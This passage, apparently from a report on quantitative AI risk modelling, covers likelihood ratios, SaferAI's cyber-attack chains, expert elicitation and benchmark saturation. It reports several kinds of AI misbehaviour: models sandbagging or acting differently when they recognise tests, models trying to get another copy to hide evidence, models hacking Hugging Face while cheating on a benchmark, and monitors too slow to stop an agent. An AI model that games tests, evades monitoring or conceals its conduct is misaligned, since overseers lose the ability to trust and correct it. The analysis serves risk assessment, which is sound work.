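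Underestimating progress distorts an unconditional estimate more than a conditional one. In the cyber example, the forecaster gives a pass on A a 20.8% chance, and puts the risk at 5.8% after a pass and 1.0% after a fail, for an overall estimate of 2%. If the true chance of a pass was 60%, her overall estimate should have been 3.9%, but her estimate after a pass would still be 5.8%. An analyst who had kept only the ratio of 3 and applied it to the corrected 3.9% would get 10.8%, almost twice the forecaster's 5.8%. It is therefore safer to record the conditional probabilities and the chance the forecaster gave to the reading, and to recalculate the ratio whenever the starting estimate changes.

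## Passing indicator readings through a model of how harm happens

The methods described so far weight each reading and apply it directly to the risk of harm. An analyst can instead model the steps that lead to harm, use each reading to update only the step it bears on, and then estimate the risk from all the steps together. BET_EF, the model for forecasting eruptions, does this in part, since its experts assign each signal to one stage of an eruption.

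SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, published a detailed version for AI in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, work through six steps. They choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the baseline risk, choose key risk indicators, ask experts how the indicators change each part, and combine the answers by simulation. The parts multiply:

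expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

If 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected harm is $2 million a year. Separating the factors shows how AI would add to the harm. A model that writes better malware raises the probability of success, and one that automates routine work lets each group attack more often.

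### Scenarios, steps and the baseline

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, SaferAI grades attackers on RAND's five-level scale, from amateur hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The categories allow 560 combinations, so SaferAI kept a few that were realistic, common in the past or likely to become easier with AI. This selection favours familiar attacks over new ones. Murray and colleagues think the bias is tolerable because their estimates cover only the next 12 months.

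The second step breaks the probability of success into stages. SaferAI takes these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods that lists 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But an expert estimating a broad stage can allow for routes that nobody has listed, and a finer breakdown loses that knowledge.

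The rule for combining stages depends on how they relate:

| Relation | Rule | Result for 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AND: attackers need both | p₁ × p₂ | 0.12 |
| OR: either is enough, and attackers can try both | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.58 |
| CHOICE: either is enough, but attackers can try only one | Average, weighted by how often they choose each | 0.35 if they choose each equally often |

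The AND rule doesn't require the stages to be independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. The OR rule does require the routes to be independent. A company with poor defences, for example, may be open to both routes, and then the second route adds less than the formula implies.

The third step is to estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. The researchers used incident reports, case studies and crime statistics. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline, and one reviewer caught all three errors the researchers had planted. The data are poor even in this well-documented field, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often hide their losses.

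### From a benchmark task to a probability

SaferAI considered safeguard tests, uplift studies and incident reports as key risk indicators, but chose benchmarks because they are cheap and allow comparisons between AI models. It looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model to grade answers. The two it kept were Cybench, which contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the experts had to guess from a model's technical skill when they assessed phishing.

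Each factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks. The benchmarks have five performance levels each, so using both would mean asking about 25 combinations for every factor.

The researchers then rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five that span the range. For each task, they ask the expert to imagine an AI model for which this is the hardest task it can solve more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates how likely a particular criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at a particular stage. For the other factors, the expert estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage.

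The expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and how confident she is that the truth lies between them. For example, she might give a best guess of 30%, a range of 15% to 55%, and 80% confidence in that range. People asked for an interval at a set confidence level, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow. Letting them choose the range first and then rate their confidence in it is meant to reduce that overconfidence.

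These questions belong to the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a structured form of expert elicitation. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and reasons, and then revise their answers in private. The organisers combine the revised answers. The discussion can reveal that two experts understood a question differently, and revising in private makes it easier to disagree with a dominant colleague.

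A chain with ten factors and five tasks per benchmark requires 50 answers, each made up of four numbers and given twice. Murray and colleagues report that one chain can take up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, they don't ask about stages at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI can help little there.

### Simulating the total

SaferAI arranges the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and quantities in which arrows run from each one to those it directly affects. Each item has a set of probabilities for each state of the items that point to it. The benchmark scores come first, with arrows leading from them to the factors. An analyst who doesn't know how a model would score can instead enter a probability for each possible score.

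A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, then carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total:

1. For every expert and every factor, the researchers fit a probability curve to the four numbers.
2. The program picks an expert at random and draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves.
3. It combines these values into one figure for expected annual harm.
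4. It repeats the second and third steps many times, and the spread of the results represents the uncertainty.

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one stage is often pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives two stages a probability of 0.1 each and another gives them 0.5 each. Multiplying each expert's two probabilities gives 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. If the program picked an expert at random for each stage, the average would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

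The resulting distribution covers uncertainty about the average annual harm, but not random variation from year to year. A 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack has an expected annual harm of $20 million, and so do 200 attacks a year that cost $100,000 each. To estimate the probability of a major incident, an analyst has to keep the number of attacks and the damage per attack separate until the end of the calculation.

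### How the bottleneck sets an indicator's weight

In the cyber example, indicators can also act through a chain of steps. Suppose five groups each try once a year to carry out an attack that causes a billion-dollar loss. They must break in, take control of the network and then cause the loss. Indicator A, the exploit benchmark, is relevant to the first step. With help from a model that passes A, the groups would break in on one in ten of the attempts where they would otherwise have failed to.

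| | Break in | Take control | Cause $1 billion loss | Success per attempt | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in is hard, no pass | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40% | 2.0% |
| Breaking in is hard, pass on A | 0.118 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.36% | 11.3% |
| Taking control is hard, no pass | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.40% | 2.0% |
| Taking control is hard, pass on A | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.44% | 2.2% |

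The final column is 1 − (1 − success per attempt)⁵. The same reading raises the risk more than fivefold if breaking in is the bottleneck, but hardly at all if a later stage is. Raising a stage's probability from p can multiply the success rate by at most 1 ÷ p, which is 50 in the first case and 2 in the second.

To turn these figures into likelihood ratios, the analyst needs her estimate from before the test, which already allows for a possible pass. If she gives a pass a 20.8% chance, as before, that estimate is 3.9% in the first case and 2.0% in the second, and the ratios for a pass are 3.1 and 1.1. The ratio of 3 she assumed for A is therefore about right if breaking in is the bottleneck, and far too high if it isn't.

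An indicator's weight can also change even if the indicator does not. If companies fixed their software faster, breaking in could become the bottleneck and A would start to matter. In the second case, B would be the indicator to watch if the hacking competitions mainly test the ability to take control of a network. The same improvement at that stage, from 0.02 to 0.118, would bring the yearly risk to 11.3% even if A did not change.

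C, the safeguard test, also fits naturally into the chain. Suppose breaking in is the bottleneck and a model passes A, but attackers get past its safeguards in only a quarter of their attempts. They break in at the improved rate in that quarter and at the old rate in the rest, so the yearly risk is 4.4% instead of 11.3%. Perfect safeguards would return the risk to the baseline of 2.0%, but would reduce a multiplied index to zero.

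A and B no longer count twice as evidence for the same claim, because each sets the value of a different stage. This solves only part of the problem, because if the experts overrate how much benchmark skill helps in a real attack, they will probably do so at both stages, and the errors will multiply.

### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join the elicitation, and nine accepted. The nine experts made estimates for one scenario, in which a group of about ten criminals attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate experts.

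They compared the baseline with the best AI of October 2025, which they defined by two scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench, and OpenAI's Codex, running o3, had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Newer models have since exceeded both scores.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected annual harm with October 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Higher, with the largest proportional rise |
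| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal and sell login details | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's service with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional power utility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a multi-state power utility | Higher |
| OC5 | Theft of military designs | Lower |

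Harm was therefore higher in seven of the nine. The two falls are weak evidence that AI makes those attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baselines had long upper tails, and the simulated experts often replaced these baselines with much narrower, more symmetrical ranges.

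This can reverse a result, as an example with invented numbers shows. For quantities such as damage, the researchers use a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline damage has a lowest value of $10,000, a best guess of $20,000 and a highest value of $180,000, so the average is $45,000. A simulated expert then gives $15,000, $25,000 and $50,000 for attackers with AI. The best guess is now 25% higher, but the average has fallen by 39% to $27,500.

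None of the four factors drove the increases in every scenario. The number of attacks grew most for invoice phishing and data theft. More groups attacked small companies with ransomware, but there was little sign that they would move on to large ones.

The study also contains a bottleneck like the one in the worked example. For the sabotage of a large utility, the simulated experts thought AI at the October 2025 level could not help much with sophisticated exploits. They expected that a model that solved every task on both benchmarks could help with them, which would make the attack more likely to succeed. A very high score on either benchmark would therefore change the risk estimate for this scenario much more than a moderate score, which would have little effect.

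The human experts' estimates also implied different weights for the two benchmarks, rising more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench may be the better indicator because it uses real flaws, or its five chosen tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

### How the human and simulated experts compared

The human experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied widely, and varied more as the benchmark task got harder. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

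An expert whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's has some reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between distance from the group and width of range for each expert, and it averaged only 0.38. For one expert it was 0.08, almost no relationship. Another expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

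The researchers simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five detailed profiles, such as that of a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each question, Claude identified the skills the benchmark task required, then gave a range and a best guess. One human expert reviewed all the results for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The gaps in quantities affect the total more, because three of the four factors multiplied to get expected harm are quantities. If each were half the human figure, expected harm would be an eighth as large. In the study, the human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'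 did.

The simulated experts' risk estimates were also inconsistent. The imagined model can solve the hardest task named and all the easier ones, so naming a harder task should never lower the estimated risk, but sometimes it did. The researchers suggest that the simulated experts may have judged how relevant a task was to the attack instead of what it implied about the model's general skill, or that the difficulty ranking was wrong. The human experts may have avoided the mistake only because they saw all the tasks at once.

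Five profiles of one model are also unlikely to be as independent as five human experts. Their answers varied less than the human ones, which may reflect shared assumptions more than certainty. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates for comparison, so the study can't show whether the close match on probabilities holds for sabotage or espionage.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a further concern in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts and has several authors who work at SaferAI. Simulated experts come from the same kind of system whose danger they are estimating, and a more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers. Workshop participants still saw a strong case for testing the approach, because few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack.

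### Errors in both directions

Several simplifications probably make the chain's estimates too low. The first is leaving out attacks by routes that nobody modelled. Analysts usually allow for these with a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm occurs in some other way, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the worked example where taking control is hard, if each attempt after a pass on A also had a 0.2% chance of succeeding by an unlisted route, the yearly risk would be 3.2% instead of 2.2%.

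The chain also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although an easier attack should attract more of them. When the two rise together, the average of their products is higher than the product of their averages, as with the two experts above. Jackson and colleagues say that independence between factors is "rarely justified", partly because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the relationship between every pair of factors would take a lot of work, since five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45. An expert might also estimate those relationships so badly that including them made the result worse.

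A third cause is thin tails. The experts give a range for the average damage, and few people can account for rare disasters when they estimate an average. If one attack in 10,000 costs $10 billion, it adds $1 million to the average for every attack, which may be more than all the ordinary losses add. Underweighting such extremes is a serious problem when the aim is to estimate the risk of a billion-dollar incident, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling them separately.

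Because any set of scenarios leaves some out, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models in effect give lower bounds on risk. They think a lower bound can be enough to decide which defence to improve first, but not to show that a system is safe.

Other assumptions push the estimates up, so a result may not be a lower bound even for the scenario it covers. SaferAI holds defences fixed in its chains while attackers adopt AI, although companies can use AI to find and repair their own flaws. It also assumes that every attacker has full access to the model's abilities. The researchers left safeguards out because determined attackers could get past them at the time, but this assumption becomes less accurate as safeguards improve.

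A chain can also pass on errors in its inputs. If a model deliberately underperforms on tests, or its testers don't bring out its full ability, every factor linked to a benchmark will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other factor if they included it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but consider the results suitable for comparisons, such as judging which stage of an attack deserves more defence. Such comparisons are reasonable where the human and simulated experts agree, as they mostly do on the probabilities of individual stages. Comparisons between scenarios are less convincing, because the narrow ranges helped reverse the direction of two of the nine results.

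A better test would compare the chains' predictions with what happens. One of SaferAI's ransomware chains predicts that each group will launch many more attacks once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, and the researchers think security companies would notice the increase. If no increase appeared, the researchers would have reason to revise that factor and could leave the others alone. A single overall estimate that proved wrong wouldn't show them which factor to revise.

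### Networks that include the defenders

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with one that some of them developed earlier. The earlier method also uses a Bayesian network but doesn't follow particular attacks. Its network contains the main influences on cyber risk, including defensive measures, and outputs the probability that the risk has crossed a threshold set in advance. This suits a regulator who needs to know when to require an audit or pause a release.

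Bayesian networks also have drawbacks. They can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. They also need a probability for every combination of an event's causes, so the number of judgements grows as fast as it does with conditional ratios. SaferAI avoids most of these judgements by linking each stage only to a benchmark and the stage before it. But its network can't be used to estimate some things that a full one could, such as how success at one stage changes the odds of success at another.

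Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, as climate science does. Two models might produce different estimates of annual damage but still point to the same defence as the one that would reduce it most. That agreement is informative only if different people built the models and consulted different experts, for the same reason that ten similar benchmarks are little more informative than one.

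### Biological weapons and loss of control

SaferAI designed its method to extend beyond cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using the method's elicitation and simulation steps for biological weapons, where an attacker also has to complete a series of difficult stages. The main obstacle is that experts on biological attacks have to reason mostly about events that have never happened, while cybersecurity experts can consult decades of breach reports. The proposal therefore calls for a broader panel that includes specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, with more training in estimating probabilities.

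Others have estimated biological risk without a full chain. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is an earlier attempt to convert test results into risk estimates, and gives medians and ranges from its author and reviewers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports direct estimates from 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

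Experts who estimate the risk directly can use whatever they know, including how governments might respond and routes to harm that a chain would miss. But if two experts give 0.3% and 3%, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the number of terrorists, the difficulty of growing a virus or the speed of the public health response. With a chain, they estimate each of these separately. Using both methods seems wise, because a large gap between the results would show that the chain had left something out or that the experts had not thought through the steps.

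Loss of control is much harder to model as a chain of steps. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) concluded that every stage of the quantitative method fails for this risk. There is no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK to supply the steps, no catastrophic case to supply a baseline, and no mature test of whether a model is inclined to escape control. The loss-of-control score described earlier can't replace these missing inputs, because it multiplies test scores rather than probabilities.

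Carlucci and colleagues, one of whom works at SaferAI, instead used three qualitative methods from safety engineering for finding ways a system can become unsafe without any single part failing. They studied a typical AI company that lets an AI agent write its internal code, and reconstructed the company's controls from public documents. The documents named someone with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but nobody with authority to reduce it. Monitoring could also take 30 minutes to raise an alarm, which may be too slow for an agent that makes many changes in that time.

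Findings like these don't produce a probability, but they suggest what to measure. A company could record how long its monitors take to respond and how much an agent can do in that time. If the response time stayed at 30 minutes while the amount an agent could do grew, people would be losing the ability to step in, whatever the model scored on a benchmark.

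## When the calculated result should not be accepted as it stands

Suppose a model passes benchmark A, and the rule a team fixed in January raises the risk estimate from 2% to 5.8%. An expert on the team thinks 5.8% is too high. She may be right, but her dislike of the number isn't evidence against it. She has to identify an assumption in the calculation that failed, and support this with evidence other than the 5.8% itself. She can test her objection by asking whether she would make the same complaint about the benchmark if the model had failed it and the estimate had dropped to 1.0%.

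### Saturated benchmarks

Nearly every new model passes a saturated benchmark, whether or not an incident is coming, so the likelihood ratio for a pass approaches 1. Once benchmark A is saturated, the chance of a pass might be 99% if an incident is coming and 97% if not, which gives a ratio of 1.02 instead of 3. A team that kept multiplying the odds by 3 for each new model would raise its risk estimate from 2% to 5.8%, 15.5% and then 35.5% over three releases, even though the second and third passes were almost certain in advance.

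Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's attack models, is saturated. According to AI World, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 17% of it, and Claude Mythos Preview later solved 100% on the first attempt. Anthropic had already declared the benchmark saturated when it released Claude Opus 4.6, which preceded Mythos Preview.

An analyst has good grounds for retiring Cybench, but it is not yet clear whether the other benchmark, BountyBench, should be retired too. *BountyBench* (2025) sets three kinds of task on 25 real software systems: finding a new flaw, exploiting a known one and repairing it. These may saturate at different times. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page, part of a database of test results, covers only ten AI agents and has results for 28% of the possible pairs of agent and task. Those results can't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

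Saturation can also make an estimate too low if someone reads a flat score as a lack of progress. Epoch AI describes a 2026 case in which GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked similar because scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them, but Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

That comparison suggests testing whether the suspect benchmark separates two models that a harder benchmark clearly separates. If it doesn't, the analyst should stop using it as evidence of either higher or lower risk. She can't discard its passes because they raise the estimate and then cite its flat scores as reassurance. Results from before the benchmark saturated still count, including the first pass on A.

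### Models that have seen the test or recognise it

A model may pass A because the questions, or their answers, were in its training data. The direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls. If there is no time for that, the analyst can include the possibility of a leak in the ratio. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the questions leaked, and that a model trained on them passes 95% of the time whether or not an incident is coming:

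P(pass | incident coming) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845

P(pass | no incident coming) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725

The ratio falls from 3 to 1.17, and the estimate rises to 2.3% instead of 5.8%. Even if a leak is probable, the pass still counts as some evidence, so an expert who wants to ignore it completely has to show that the leak is close to certain.

Test recognition is harder to correct for, because it isn't obvious which way it skews the result. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how such a model can look less dangerous because it underperforms on capability tests or acts more cooperatively than it otherwise would. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns more generally that recognition can make a reading too high or too low, and that a test which seems realistic to one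 generation of models may not seem so to the next.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. An expert who assumed that models always behave better when they recognise a test would have adjusted these results in the wrong direction.

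In the experiment, telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. The largest gaps between tests and real use were in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. So a model's remark in a transcript that it is probably being tested isn't enough to set a reading aside. The expert needs a measured gap, either between the test and real use or between two versions of the test that differ only in their apparent purpose, and she has to apply it whether it raises or lowers the reading.

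### Readings outside the range the weights were set for

Experts judge a ratio with certain models and test conditions in mind. They may have pictured a model that passes A with a few dollars' worth of computing, while the tester spends a thousand times as much. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing used during an attempt raised performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A pass at a very large budget is therefore weaker evidence about criminals who can't afford that budget, and the ratio of 3 may not apply to it.

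The highest input that SaferAI's attack models accept is an AI model that solves every task on a benchmark. A much stronger AI model would be scored the same, so the risk estimate would stop rising just when the danger might be growing fastest.

The people who set a weight should record the scores, budgets and types of model they considered, so that an expert can check whether a new reading falls outside them. Without that record, an expert could always reject the calculated result by objecting that the weight was not set for a model like the new one, because every new frontier model differs from earlier ones in some respect.

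### A changed link between indicator and harm

An indicator can still measure a skill accurately after the link between that skill and the harm has changed. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* gives an example from the kind of hacking competitions that make up indicator B. In its study, most novices and technically trained users failed the harder challenges, even with eight hours and chatbots running the best models of August 2025. People without cyber expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents. When only a specialist could turn a model's skill into an attack, a pass on B was weak evidence about what amateurs could do. A pass is now evidence about a much larger group of possible attackers, which is a reason to raise B's ratio. There is also a reason to lower it, because RAND observes that tests of attack skills leave out whatever AI does for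 defenders.

The link between an indicator and risk can even reverse. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies. The reported incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, so a sudden improvement might mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

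Whether an almost clean test record raises or lowers the risk estimate depends on what share of dangerous models hide their behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of safe models would get such a record, as would 20% of dangerous models that don't hide their behaviour and 95% of those that do. If no dangerous models hide their behaviour, the likelihood ratio for danger is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, so the record lowers the risk estimate. If 80% of them do, the ratio is 1.6 and the record raises the estimate. At 40%, the ratio is 1 and the record leaves the estimate unchanged.

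METR's point is therefore coherent, but it could be used to justify raising the estimate whatever the record shows. If a spotless record and a bad record both raise the estimate, something in between (perhaps a modest number of incidents that the company found and explained) has to lower it. An expert who claims that a link has changed should be able to name the result that would lower the estimate, and should have evidence of the change other than the reading itself, as RAND had from its human participants.

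### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that formulas usually predict behaviour at least as well as experts do, but in 1954 he described an exception. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would keep the 90% estimate, even though the formula is as reliable as it was before.

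The broken-leg example is convincing because the fact is easy to verify, the formula contains nothing like it, and its effect is enormous. To bring 90% down to 1%, the odds must fall from 9 to 1 to 1 to 99, which takes a likelihood ratio of 1/891. If the true ratio were five times as large, the estimate would still be under 5%. Most claims of special knowledge don't meet these conditions. A feeling that the company has a good safety culture isn't easy to verify, and reasonable people could put its likelihood ratio anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Studies of adjusted forecasts address how often experts recognise facts that do meet the conditions.

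A case from July 2026 may be a real example of a calculated result that should not be accepted as it stands. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to do this was no surprise, because benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to it. Anyone who raised an estimate of the models' hacking skill after the incident would therefore have counted much of the evidence twice.

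A and B measure skill and C measures safeguards, so none of them shows whether a model will choose to attack a company without being asked. The incident is easy to verify and falls outside all three, so it meets two of the conditions for a broken leg. Its size is less certain, since one intrusion during a test is far short of a billion-dollar loss. The worked example's definition of the harm also counts an incident only if "the attackers relied on an AI model", and it is unclear whether that covers an attack with no human attacker. Changing the definition would be better than forcing the incident into an estimate of something else.

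### When one likelihood ratio is not enough

Even if nothing has gone wrong with A, the experts may not know its ratio well enough to justify a single answer. If careful people put the ratio anywhere between 1.5 and 6, a pass takes the 2% estimate to anywhere between 3.0% and 10.9%:

| Ratio for a pass on A | Revised odds | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 49 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3 to 49 | 5.8% |
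| 6 | 6 to 49 | 10.9% |

Reporting 5.8% alone would hide most of this. But the range doesn't support going back to 2%, because every ratio in it is above 1. Someone could defend keeping the estimate at 2% only if they thought a pass might be no evidence.

The uncertainty matters only if it could change the decision. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards if the estimate reaches 5%. It reaches 5% at a ratio of about 2.6, so the experts need to settle only whether the ratio is above or below that. If the promise applied at 2.5%, every ratio in the range would trigger it, and the experts would not need to narrow the range further. The company can test the objection by asking several experts separately for the ratio, before anyone has seen the result, and checking whether the decision changes within the range of their answers.

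As a strict Bayesian would point out, the analyst can always assign a probability to each possible ratio and average the results, and this may be the best way to make a single decision. But the average depends on the probabilities she assigns, and two analysts with the same evidence might assign different ones without being able to justify the difference.

### Belief and plausibility

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief on this problem in May 2026. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates randomness from ignorance with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. There are three reasonable answers about the next roll:

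- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side certainly has one, so it is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains once the evidence against a star is removed. Two sides are certainly blank, so it is 4/6.
- **Probability**, if the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. If you saw every side of the die, all three numbers would be the same.

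For AI risk, Lohn proposes that experts give a triplet [C, N, I], where C is how certain they are of a catastrophe, N is how certain they are that there won't be one, and I is how much they don't know. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C ÷ (C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] if she thinks she has complete knowledge of a random process, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if she thinks she knows almost nothing. A policymaker would want to know which she means, since more research could change the second estimate far more easily than the first.

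Two groups can share a Belief while their probabilities differ 250-fold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Lohn shows that [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those figures. If so, the groups would agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them, so this is only a possibility, but it would be easy to ask. Lohn recommends still asking for a probability and adding two questions: how certain are you that this will happen, and how certain are you that it won't?

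Combining several experts' triplets is less satisfactory. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the result depends heavily on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent and on how the analyst handles conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
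|---|---|---|---|
| The experts don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The experts are certain of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The experts are certain of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certain, but only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certain, but only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The 4.2% deserves particular caution. Bayes' rule gives this result if each expert started from a 50% chance of catastrophe and found independent evidence against it. If both had started from 2% and found independent evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the correct combined estimate would be 68%. Someone who applied Dempster's rule to a rare harm without considering the experts' starting estimates could report a low number even though both had found evidence that raised their estimates.

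Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. A wide gap between Belief and Plausibility is compatible with almost any outcome, so it is hard to score later. The brief notes that ordinary cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics, so probability often suits them. For the cyber example, the best use of these ideas is probably to keep the calculated estimate, publish the range from 3.0% to 10.9% beside it, and ask the two extra questions. Triplets are more useful for estimating the risk of human extinction, where nearly all the uncertainty is ignorance.

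### The recession that did not arrive

Economists have more experience of deciding whether to believe a composite indicator. The Conference Board, a business research group, combines ten measures, such as building permits, share prices and consumer expectations, into a Leading Economic Index for the United States. It judges a fall in the index by how long it lasts, how deep it is and how many components share in it. From the summer of 2022 the index signalled a coming recession, but none came. By February 2024 the Conference Board had dropped the signal, although the index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row, to its lowest level since April 2020 (Reuters, 2024). The fall had become less widespread, as six of the ten components had contributed positively over the previous six months.

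The people who ignored the signal in 2022 turned out to be right, but that doesn't show that they had a good reason at the time. Suppose recessions begin in 15% of years and the signal has a likelihood ratio of 10, which would make it better than any of the currency-crisis indicators. The signal then raises the chance of a recession to 64%. Even with an indicator this good, no recession would follow more than a third of the time, so a single false alarm is weak evidence that it has stopped working. Part of the mistake was to treat a probable recession as a certain one.

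To overrule the index in 2022, a forecaster needed evidence that the link had changed, for example that falls in the same components had stopped coming before falls in employment and output. General optimism about the economy would not have been enough. The question came up again with the next recession signal, which the Conference Board (2026) dates to September 2025. In July 2026 the Conference Board found that the index's six-month growth had turned positive for the first time in over four years, so growth had stayed negative even while the signal was off. Forecasters who followed only the signal would have seen two alarms, when the underlying growth rate showed one long period of weakness that varied in strength.

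### The Basel buffer guide

Bank regulators have written the distinction between a calculated result and a final decision into an international standard. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision created a countercyclical capital buffer. This is extra capital that banks build up while lending is booming and can use to absorb losses afterwards. The size of the buffer starts from one indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the amount by which private debt as a percentage of national income exceeds its long-term trend. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) converts it like this:

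- If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the guide is 0%.
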